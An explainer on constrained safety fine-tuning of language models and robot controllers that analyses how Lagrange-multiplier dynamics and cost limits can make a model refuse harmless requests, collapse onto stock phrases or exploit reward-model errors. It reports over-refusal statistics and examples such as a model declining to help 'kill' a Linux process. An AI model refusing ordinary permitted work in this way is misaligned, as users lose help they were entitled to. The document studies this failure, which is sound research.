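# Why constrained optimization can destroy pretrained behavior during safety fine-tuning

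## What constrained safety fine-tuning optimizes and what can be lost

Constrained safety fine-tuning trains an AI system to be as useful as possible while keeping measured harm under a fixed limit. It starts with a model that already has skills, such as a language model trained on a large body of text or a robot controller trained on recorded runs. Robotics researchers developed the approach for machines that must stay within a fuel limit or a safe zone, and a group at Peking University applied it to chatbots in work published in 2024.

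A constrained fine-tuning run can meet its safety limit and still leave the model worse than before. For example, a chatbot may start declining ordinary questions it used to answer, or a robot may stay out of the danger zone because it has nearly stopped moving. These models have lost prior competence, meaning the things they could already do well before safety fine-tuning, including tasks unrelated to safety.

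### A pretrained model as a set of probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these along a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Pretraining fits these probabilities to an enormous collection of documents. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. It has the knowledge, but it spreads probability over anything that a web page might contain next. Fine-tuning shifts that probability toward the kinds of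 response that people want. A model can therefore lose competence without losing knowledge, if fine-tuning makes the good answer improbable.

In reinforcement learning, a policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a chatbot, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model being trained. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before safety fine-tuning.

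Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to shift the probabilities. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score $r$ for helpfulness. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more probable. The standard reward model predicts preferences from only the difference between two scores, so a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. A lead of 2 points predicts that a human would choose the higher-scoring response about 88 percent of the time.

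Because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, pushing its score up eventually stops helping. Training past the point where the score still tracks what people want is overoptimization. The common guard against it is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

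The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this quantity from the reward. The penalty is large when the policy assigns high probability to outputs that were very unlikely under the reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

### The constrained problem and the price of harm

Plain RLHF uses one score for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constrained version separates them by adding a learned cost model, which gives each response a cost $c$ for harmfulness. The expected cost must not exceed a limit $d$.

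The mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process. An agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives both a reward and a cost, after which the environment moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and action. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy can expect and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. A robot collects both over many steps, so its training usually needs critics, networks that predict the future reward or future cost of an action. For a chatbot the process shrinks to a single step: a prompt arrives from a dataset $D$, the policy produces one response, and the two models score it. With the KL penalty included, the problem is

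$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The limit is feasible if some policy within reach of training can satisfy it.

Optimizers for neural networks handle a single objective more easily than an objective with a side condition, so the standard move is to fold the condition in. The result is the Lagrangian, which has an extra variable $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier:

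$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalized. While the expected cost is over the limit, the bracket $J_C(\pi) - d$ is positive, so minimizing over $\lambda$ raises $\lambda$. Once the expected cost falls below the limit, the bracket is negative and $\lambda$ decreases toward zero. In practice, primal-dual training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$ according to the violation, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes for language models.

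An invented example shows how the multiplier $\lambda$ can change which response training favors. Suppose a helpful and harmless answer has reward $r = 3$ and cost $c = -1$, and a flat refusal of the same question has $r = -1$ and $c = -4$. Both count as harmless because their costs are negative. Leaving the KL penalty aside, each response scores $r - \lambda c$. At $\lambda = 1$ the answer scores 4 and the refusal 3, so training favors the answer. At $\lambda = 2$ the answer scores 5 and the refusal 7, so training favors the refusal. Violations on other prompts have raised $\lambda$, which applies to all prompts. Because the constraint limits the average cost, lowering $c$ improves a response's score even when the response was already harmless.

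### Safe RLHF, a run that worked

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) brought this scheme to language models with *Safe RLHF*. They started from Alpaca-7B, a conversational model that gave harmful answers about as readily as harmless ones, and trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

In each round, the current model wrote three to six responses to every prompt. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant free of risk in all 14 listed categories, which included hate speech and financial crime. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other quality each time. Separating the two matters most for requests such as how to become a serial killer, where a fuller answer is both more helpful and more harmful. If asked for a single overall preference, workers would have to decide for themselves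 how to weigh the two. With separate questions, workers agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when Dai and colleagues asked for one overall judgment.

The helpfulness comparisons trained the reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons and the safe and unsafe labels trained the cost model. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so that scores above zero mean harmful. The expected cost had to stay at or below 0 in the first round and at or below −3, well within the harmless range, in the second and third. Before those later rounds, the researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that had succeeded. Between a quarter and a third of the prompts in every round were unrelated to safety, and an additional loss kept the policy close to Alpaca's original instruction data.

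On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08 percent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 percent for the final model, Beaver-v3. Human judges comparing responses side by side also rated Beaver-v3 more helpful, by 364 Elo points. Under the standard Elo formula, that corresponds to winning about 89 percent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the helpfulness lead was 245 points.

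Damage therefore isn't inevitable, since a constrained run can improve both of the qualities being measured. But Alpaca-7B was a weak model with a lot of room to improve and not much to lose. The evaluation prompts came largely from safety categories and attacks, and Dai and colleagues compared responses directly instead of using standard benchmarks, so the Elo gain doesn't show how training affected skills such as arithmetic or programming. They also guarded against overoptimization by hand, testing copies of the model from different points in the run and keeping one that was "sufficiently trained but not over-optimized".

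The models are old, but the formulation is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard constrained RLHF objective and still takes its reward and cost scores from the released Beaver models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors. Some replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs, and one, SafeDPO, replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training.

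### Four kinds of loss

The most familiar damage is over-refusal, in which a model refuses or evades a harmless request, often because the request sounds harmful. In 2023, a common test was to ask how to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a program. Lambert quotes a reply from that period in which the model declines to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". He warns against blaming the training algorithm alone, because system prompts and the developers' choice of data also shaped such replies. He reports that over-refusal has since become less prominent.

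Recent models still refuse harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found that they refused between 0.26 and 40.70 percent of harmless prompts. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80 percent of queries that seemed harmful but were not. Across their 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones ($r = -0.032$), so the models that refused more harmless prompts were not noticeably safer. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80 percent of harmless prompts and complied with only 0.16 percent of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B, the model with the most refusals, still complied with 11.70 percent of harmful prompts. The 21 models went through many different kinds of post-training, so these results measure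 how common over-refusal is but can't establish that constrained optimization causes it.

Whether a refusal is excessive depends on who is judging. Dai and colleagues list the request "Explain the advantages of restricting access to education" among the successful attacks. Beaver-v2 answered it with arguments about academic standards and crowded classrooms, while Beaver-v3 refused. The researchers count the refusal as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate would probably consider it a loss.

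Fine-tuning can also lower capability on unrelated tasks. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, its scores on public language benchmarks dropped, and the researchers mixed pretraining text into the run to restore them. The developers of the first Qwen models reported in 2023 that preference tuning raised the models' human ratings but lowered their benchmark scores. Lambert recounts both cases and a contrary one, in which Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks after reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone.

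A third loss is variety in the output. The model still answers, but with more hedging and stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without a KL penalty, maximizing a learned reward can collapse the policy onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Even with the penalty, the policy can lose much of its variety. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten good answers and the fine-tuned policy always gives the same one. The divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight used in Safe RLHF, the penalty is only 0.23 points, so a modest gain in score would outweigh it.

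In robotics, the corresponding damage is a control policy that stays safe by doing little. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a controller on recorded data for BallCircle, a simulated task in which a ball earns reward for circling and incurs cost for leaving a safe zone. Before fine-tuning, the controller earned a reward of 166.0 at a cost of 11.0, within the limit of 20. After 100 steps of constrained fine-tuning, starting from the unmodified pretrained policy and critics, the cost was 0.0 and the reward 54.7. The controller had lost two thirds of its reward to reduce a cost that already met the limit. By step 500 the reward had risen to 176.6, still below the 241.7 of a controller that had learned from scratch.

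The task allowed a much higher reward. When Chen and colleagues corrected the pretrained critics before fine-tuning and kept the same rule for updating the multiplier, the same starting controller reached a reward of 580.3 within 100 steps, with a cost of 19.2.

### Why meeting the limit doesn't protect competence

The condition $J_C(\pi) \le d$ contains no term for prior competence. A chatbot that refuses every prompt can satisfy it, and so can a robot that stands still in a safe place or a model that remains polite but can no longer do arithmetic. The condition does not distinguish these policies from a careful and capable one that also satisfies it.

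Only the rest of the objective can protect pretrained behavior, and its protection is incomplete. The reward term favors useful behavior, but its influence relative to cost shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. Expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the training prompts, so neither measures a skill that those prompts never exercise, such as translating Finnish. Yet the same network parameters produce every response, so an update made to reduce harm on one prompt can change the response to an unrelated prompt outside the training set, and no part of the objective above measures that change.

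That explains how a run can lose competence and still count as a success. It doesn't explain why a particular run does so, since Safe RLHF and the BallCircle controller both optimized reward under a cost limit and had very different results. The main possible causes are multiplier dynamics, cost-model error and distribution shift. When a policy starts over the cost limit, standard updates may make the multiplier overshoot and oscillate, as *CSPO* (2026) illustrates on a toy problem, and while the multiplier is too high, refusal and inaction score better than useful work. An inaccurate cost model can penalize harmless responses or reward phrasings that only look safe. Under distribution shift, where inputs or responses differ from those a model was trained on, a reward model, cost model or critic that was accurate on its own training data can steer the policy wrongly.

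## Writing the objective, and how its solution reweights the pretrained model

Before training begins, the objective and the cost limit already determine much of what will happen to the pretrained model. For any fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the optimal policy has a short formula that includes the reference model as a factor. The formula shows which pretrained preferences survive safety fine-tuning and how quickly the others weaken as $\lambda$ increases.

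### The best policy at a fixed price of harm

Hold $\lambda$ still and take a single prompt $x$. The term $\lambda d$ in the Lagrangian doesn't depend on the policy, so the task is to choose response probabilities that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Now define a policy $\pi_\lambda$ that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential factor:

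$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The number $Z_\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique optimum. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak et al., 2022) gives this proof for a reward with a KL penalty, and the same proof holds when $r - \lambda c$ replaces the reward.

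Dividing the probabilities of two responses removes $Z_\lambda(x)$ and leaves their odds:

$$\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}\right) \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\,(c_1 - c_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The solution corrects the pretrained odds for reward and then for cost. Only the cost correction contains $\lambda$. A response that the reference model never gives stays at probability zero, but a rare one can become dominant if its cost is low enough.

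*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update. The pretrained model is the prior, the scores are the evidence, and the fine-tuned policy approximates the posterior. In the constrained version, raising $\lambda$ gives the evidence about harm more weight without changing the prior. Without a KL penalty, there is no prior to keep the policy from collapsing. In the paper's example, a model trained only to avoid toxic text may end up repeating a single nonsensical but nontoxic sequence.

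The product can also be applied in two steps. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) first trains a policy for reward and then retrains it for safety. The paper proves that, at the right multiplier, the second step multiplies the reward-trained policy by $\exp(-\lambda c/\beta)$, which gives the constrained optimum. The steps can be done in either order. The paper's algorithm runs the safety step with a KL weight of $\beta/\lambda$. The problem with a rising multiplier is that it weakens the penalty for leaving the starting model, and doubling $\lambda$ halves that penalty.

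The formula also applies to diffusion models, which generate an image or other sample by removing noise in many small steps. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) defines its target model by multiplying each pretrained step by $\exp(r/\beta)$. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar objective, an expected cost plus a KL penalty summed over the steps, but steers the sampling without changing the pretrained weights. This protects prior competence in the simple sense that switching off the steering restores the original model. Both papers, like Safe RLHF, penalize distance from the pretrained model with a fixed weight.

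An actual training run only approximates $\pi_\lambda$. The proof assumes the policy's probabilities can be set freely for every prompt, but a network produces all of them with the same parameters, and $\lambda$ keeps changing while the network learns. The formula is still the best available guide to the direction in which a given multiplier shifts the policy.

### How a rising price turns an answer into a refusal

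In a hypothetical example, a user makes a harmless request on a sensitive subject, such as how to store medicines safely. The policy can answer fully, answer partially or refuse, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | Cost $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Partial answer | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0 | −1 |

The cost model rates the full answer as slightly harmful, which is a mistake, but a small one. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following policies:

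| Multiplier | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 79.0% | 18.9% | 2.1% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 67.8% | 24.2% | 8.0% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 2.0% | 3.5% | 94.5% |

With no penalty on harm ($\lambda = 0$), training makes refusals rarer than in the reference model. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy still answers more than nine times out of ten. At $\lambda = 5$ it almost always refuses, although the three responses' scores have not changed. The partial answer is useful and has almost no measured harm, but its probability never exceeds about 26 percent at any $\lambda$. The refusal's harm score is so much lower that the refusal overtakes both answers as $\lambda$ increases.

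The KL penalty doesn't prevent the policy from collapsing into refusal, because the penalty is too small. The starting model refuses with probability 0.05, so a policy that always refuses has a divergence of $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0, which limits its penalty to about 3 points at $\beta = 1$. Moving from the full answer to the refusal lowers the cost by 1.5, which is worth $1.5\lambda$ points and keeps growing as $\lambda$ increases. At $\lambda = 5$ the gain is 7.5 points, against 1 point of lost reward and at most about 3 points of penalty. Training can also increase refusals easily, since a model already trained to follow instructions produces some of them.

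A larger $\beta$ slows the change. With $\beta = 5$ and $\lambda = 5$, the refusal gets only 15 percent of the probability. But primal-dual training keeps raising $\lambda$ while the limit is violated, and the cost factor depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ only through their ratio $\lambda/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ mostly means that $\lambda$ has to rise further. With a small $\beta$, the change happens at a lower $\lambda$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight used in Safe RLHF, the refusal would get 89 percent of the probability among these three responses at $\lambda = 1$.

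Some training programs also adjust $\beta$. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule that raises the KL weight whenever the divergence exceeds a target and lowers it otherwise, so the weight acts like a second Lagrange multiplier. This caps the divergence, but the cap can conflict with the cost limit. In the example, reducing the expected cost to 0 requires a divergence of at least 0.26, and reducing it to −0.9 requires at least 2.5. A cap of 0.5 is therefore compatible with the first limit but not the second. If a developer imposes both the cap and the second limit, each multiplier rises in response to the other and neither condition is met.

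### Limits that are infeasible or needlessly tight

The multiplier comes to rest when the expected cost equals the limit, or at zero if the limit is already met without any pressure. How far it must climb depends on how readily the cost responds. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, derive the rate, which in the notation used here is

$$\frac{d J_C(\pi_\lambda)}{d\lambda} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\lambda}\, c(x,y)\right]$$

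Raising $\lambda$ lowers the expected cost only where the policy still spreads its probability over responses with different costs. Once the policy gives nearly the same low-cost response every time, the variance of the cost is close to zero, and raising $\lambda$ further barely changes the expected cost.

If the three-response prompt were the whole training set, different limits would lead to these resting points:

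| Cost limit $d$ | Resting point of $\lambda$ | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 26% |
| −0.5 | 3.2 | 62% |
| −0.9 | 4.7 | 92% |
| −0.99 | 6.6 | 99% |
| −1 or lower | none | approaches 100% |

No response has a cost below −1, so a limit of −1.2 is infeasible. Because the violation never disappears, $\lambda$ grows throughout the run, and reward and pretrained preferences lose their influence. Some methods put an upper bound on $\lambda$, which stops the growth but leaves the limit violated. A limit of exactly −1 is technically feasible, since a policy that always refuses meets it, but no finite $\lambda$ produces that policy. For limits just above −1, $\lambda$ can settle at a finite value, but the resulting policy mostly refuses. Tightening the limit near −1 also requires a larger increase in $\lambda$, since the same increase lowers the cost about thirty times less at $\lambda = 6.6$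 than at $\lambda = 2$.

In a real run, the penalty weight applied to the harmless prompt depends on the rest of the data. A limit is too tight when useful answers to ordinary prompts can't score low enough to satisfy it. A limit can be below zero without being too tight. Safe RLHF's policy became more helpful even under a limit of −3, presumably because it could produce helpful answers that scored around that level.

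Slater's condition guarantees that $\lambda$ stays finite. It requires some policy that meets the limit with a margin. Wachi et al. and Latham and Moharrami both bound the resting multiplier by the amount of objective such a policy gives up, divided by its margin, so the bound grows as the margin shrinks. In the example, with constant refusal as the comparison policy, Latham and Moharrami's bound is 3.9 at a limit of 0 and 39 at a limit of −0.9. The true values are 2.0 and 4.7, so the bound is loose.

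An unhelpful policy can also easily satisfy Slater's condition. Wachi and colleagues remark that if usefulness can be ignored, a policy can be made suitably conservative by having it refuse anything potentially unsafe. The policy that shows the limit is feasible may therefore be one that developers want to avoid. A more informative check would sample responses from the reference model, discard the unhelpful ones and see whether the rest can meet the limit.

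Some procedures test feasibility before committing computation. One of the algorithms by Latham and Moharrami looks for a policy that satisfies a slightly tightened constraint and, if it can't certify one, stops and reports the failure. Experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues show why this check is useful. They let a search procedure propose pairs of score thresholds during training. It proposed pairs that the policy could not reach in practice, and without a time limit the run often spent most of its steps trying to reach them. They solved this by starting the search near the pretrained model's own scores and giving each pair at most an eighth of the training steps.

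### Making closeness to the reference model the objective

So far reward has been the goal and closeness to the reference model a penalty. The two can change places. The simplest version asks for the smallest departure from the reference model that satisfies the cost limit:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

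The same derivation, with the reward removed and $\beta$ set to 1, gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(-\lambda c(x,y)\right)$$

Two answers with equal cost now keep exactly the relative odds they had before training, whereas the reward objective changes those odds whenever the answers' rewards differ. At $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds against an equally harmless one by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so a model that used to vary its phrasing will settle on whichever version the reward model scores slightly higher.

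This version also leaves the policy unchanged, with $\lambda = 0$, if the reference model already meets the limit. The BallCircle controller met its limit before fine-tuning, so this objective would have left it as it was. The controller would then have missed the much higher reward it earned in the better of its two runs. An objective that only keeps the policy close to the reference model can preserve competence but not add to it, so it suits a model that is already good and has one specific fault.

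An objective that keeps the model close to the pretrained one doesn't make up for a badly chosen limit, however. At a limit of 0, the three-response example ends with 25.8 percent refusals under this objective and 26.4 percent under the reward objective. At a limit of −0.9, both end at 92 percent. When refusing is the main way to lower the cost, the limit determines how often the model refuses, and the objective only affects how the remaining probability is divided among the answers.

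Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, developed this form for language models. They fix the expected values of chosen features, for example that every text mentions sports and that half of them mention a woman, and look for the distribution closest to the pretrained model that has those values. The solution $p$ is unique and has the exponential form above, with one multiplier per feature. It also satisfies an exact identity. For any other distribution $q$ that meets the same conditions,

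$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A policy that meets the conditions in some other way, such as by producing only a few stock sentences, therefore moves further from the pretrained model than necessary, and the identity gives exactly how much further.

Their work also shows that an infinite multiplier doesn't always destroy pretrained behavior. If the condition is a yes-or-no rule that every output must pass, the solution removes the outputs that fail and rescales the others, which keep their relative odds. If a rule in the three-response example rejected only the full answer, the closest compliant policy would give the partial answer 83 percent of the time and refuse 17 percent of the time. With a graded cost, by contrast, an infinite multiplier leaves only the response with the lowest cost, which is the refusal.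 A yes-or-no rule treats a harmless answer and an even more harmless refusal the same, so it gives the policy no reason to prefer the refusal.

Khalifa and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 17 rules of this kind. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a list, and four required text that a classifier would label a certain way, for example as "very positive". Plain reward maximization satisfied the rules quickly and produced strings such as "beautiful beautiful quality production quality". A KL-penalized baseline satisfied them slightly more often than the new method, but with less variety and less stable training. Two sentences made up about 80 percent of 10,000 "very positive" samples from that baseline. One, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, appeared 4,418 times, and the other appeared 3,560 times.

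The result supports using closeness as the objective, with two reservations. First, some of the gain may come from how the methods fitted their targets. The new method minimized $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, which heavily penalizes the policy for dropping anything the target would produce. KL-penalized training minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, as Korbak and colleagues show in their proof, so the policy can drop most of the target's variety with little penalty. Second, and more important for safety, the new method did not fully meet its conditions. When Khalifa and colleagues asked for half of a set of generated biographies to be about women, the share rose from about 7 percent to roughly 36 percent. When they asked for biographies of scientists only, with half of them about women, 74.7 percent were of scientists. A safety team would count shortfalls of that size as violations.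 The researchers point out that perfect compliance is easy if quality doesn't matter, because a model can repeat one compliant sentence forever.

### Adding a helpfulness threshold

Developers usually want a model to become more useful as well as safer, and they can write that down as a second condition. The problem becomes to stay as close as possible to the reference model while keeping the expected cost at or below $d$ and the expected reward at or above a threshold $h$. With a second multiplier $\nu \ge 0$ for helpfulness, the solution is

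$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\nu\, r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)\right)$$

This is the same family of policies that the reward objective produces. Setting $\nu = 1/\beta$ and replacing $\lambda$ by $\lambda/\beta$ gives the earlier formula, and if $h$ equals the reward that the ordinary constrained run reaches, the two problems have the same solution. They differ in which quantities the developer fixes and which weights can fall to zero.

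| Objective | Conditions | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Cost at most $d$ | Fixed at $1/\beta$ | Rises until the cost meets $d$ |
| Minimize KL | Cost at most $d$ | None | Rises until the cost meets $d$ |
| Minimize KL | Cost at most $d$, reward at least $h$ | Rises until the reward meets $h$ | Rises until the cost meets $d$ |
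| Minimize cost plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ | Reward at least $h$ | Rises until the reward meets $h$ | Fixed at $1/\beta$ |

The objective in the first row keeps rewarding higher scores even after the reward model has stopped tracking what people want, and nothing limits how far helpfulness can fall if $\lambda$ rises. With a helpfulness threshold, the weight on reward falls once the policy is helpful enough and rises again if the pressure on cost starts to reduce helpfulness.

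A reward threshold also makes conflicts with the cost limit visible. In the three-response example, the highest possible expected reward is 0.67 with a cost limit of 0 and 0.07 with a limit of −0.9. When reward is the objective, the run with the limit of −0.9 converges, meets its limit and refuses 92 percent of the time, but the training curves for cost and $\lambda$ show no sign of failure. If the developer also requires an expected reward of at least 0.6, no policy can meet both requirements. Both multipliers then keep rising, which is a sign that the two requirements conflict.

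A fixed reward threshold is hard to interpret because reward scores have no natural zero. Latham and Moharrami note that a requirement stated relative to the reference model avoids this difficulty, for example that expected reward must not fall below the reference model's. Such a requirement is also a natural way to express that a model should not become less useful.

Latham and Moharrami's own experiment used the last form in the table, with safety as the objective and helpfulness as the condition. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of paired answers labeled for safety and helpfulness, the policy chose between two recorded responses to each of about 74,000 prompts. It had to close 70 percent of the gap between the reference policy's helpfulness score and the highest score available. The average helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the threshold, and the safety score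 improved from −1.90 to −1.60. On 7,000 test prompts, the policy slightly exceeded the threshold. So the policy could improve safety on this data and still meet the helpfulness condition, at least according to the learned scores that also drove the optimization. But it could only choose between recorded responses, so it could not invent refusals or exploit errors in the scores, which would normally cause the damage.

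### Experiments with thresholds on the reward

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues compared several of these forms on an overoptimization problem, without a cost model. GPT-2 had to write the next line in conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday dialogues, and they rated each line with two scores. METEOR measures overlap with the line a person wrote, and the intent score measures whether the generated line has the same purpose, such as asking or informing. In preliminary runs, they found that raising METEOR above 0.23 and intent above 0.48 began to lower a separate evaluation score, so they used those values as thresholds. They then trained GPT-2 with five objectives, all using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

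| Method | Objective | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of the scores | Stay within a KL target |
| PPO-SAT | Match both thresholds | None |
| μ-PPO | Minimize KL | Each score at least its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum of the scores | Each score at most its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Minimize KL | Each score equal to its threshold |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, which both make closeness to the pretrained model the objective, achieved the best evaluation scores over five random seeds. ξ-PPO scored slightly higher, possibly because the intent score drifted above its threshold under μ-PPO. The comparison was fair to the unconstrained methods, since the researchers picked the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs each, the same number they had used to find the thresholds.

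All-PPO did worse, although it met its thresholds. Its objective pushes the scores up while its constraints push them down, and in an example run both the multipliers and the scores swung throughout training. Averaging over several runs can hide such swings. Adding constraints therefore doesn't always help, since the same thresholds that helped under a KL objective did little good when the objective was still to maximize reward.

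When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 10 percent, ξ-PPO improved faster at first, because it met the easier targets early and could then reduce the divergence, but it leveled off at a lower evaluation score. Raising the thresholds by 10 percent made it put too little weight on the divergence and push the constrained scores past the point where they were useful. Finding each score's threshold separately also gave worse results than finding the two jointly.

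They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times the planned 128,000 steps, with three seeds. ξ-PPO's performance was more stable. This is expected from the formula, because ξ-PPO stops rewarding higher scores once the policy reaches its thresholds, while plain PPO keeps optimizing for them.

This is a small experiment with an old model, and the evaluation favored the idea under test. The researchers used no human judges, and their score combined measures of wording and diversity that they chose because overoptimization would show up in them. They also didn't test skills outside the dialogue task. Setting the thresholds requires a trusted measure of quality, which they acknowledge is a weakness of the whole approach.

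Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later re-tested ξ-PPO in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, with less favorable results. They ran it on Alpaca-7B, the model that Safe RLHF had started from. A large "gold" reward model represented human judgment, and smaller reward models of three sizes, trained on its labels, guided the training. They located the threshold in several trial runs and used the most cautious value. The method kept the training reward near the threshold, as its constraint required, but the gold reward kept changing. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, and the paper describes ξ-PPO as the most unstable of the compared methods on that measure.

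Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that a threshold on the learned score may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins. Many different policies have the same average score, so the policy can change without affecting the constraint. In theory, the KL objective should prevent this by selecting whichever of those policies is closest to the pretrained model, so a gold reward that keeps changing suggests that training never converged to that policy. An unstable multiplier would explain this, and Moskovitz and colleagues had already warned that the updates guarantee convergence only for the average over a run, not for the final policy.

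The re-test wasn't a strict replication, because it used one learned reward model instead of two scores computed against reference answers, and it clipped the multiplier instead of using a smooth bound. It also came from a paper that was comparing ξ-PPO with its own method. Even so, its setup is much closer to current practice than GPT-2 with METEOR scores. The failure it found would carry over to a cost limit, where a steady average cost could likewise hide ongoing changes in the policy's actual behavior.

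## Deciding whether the limit applies to averages, single prompts or rare cases

A cost limit can apply to the average cost across responses, to each response separately, or only to the highest-cost responses. This choice determines which responses the safety penalty acts on and whether it keeps acting on answers that were harmless from the start.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the Safe RLHF problem with a limit on every response, so that no answer to any prompt could have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead. An average of zero still allows harmful answers if other answers have low enough costs to balance them. They therefore added an adjustable offset to control how often harmful answers occur, which gave the limit of −3 in rounds two and three.

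### How an average limit puts pressure on harmless answers

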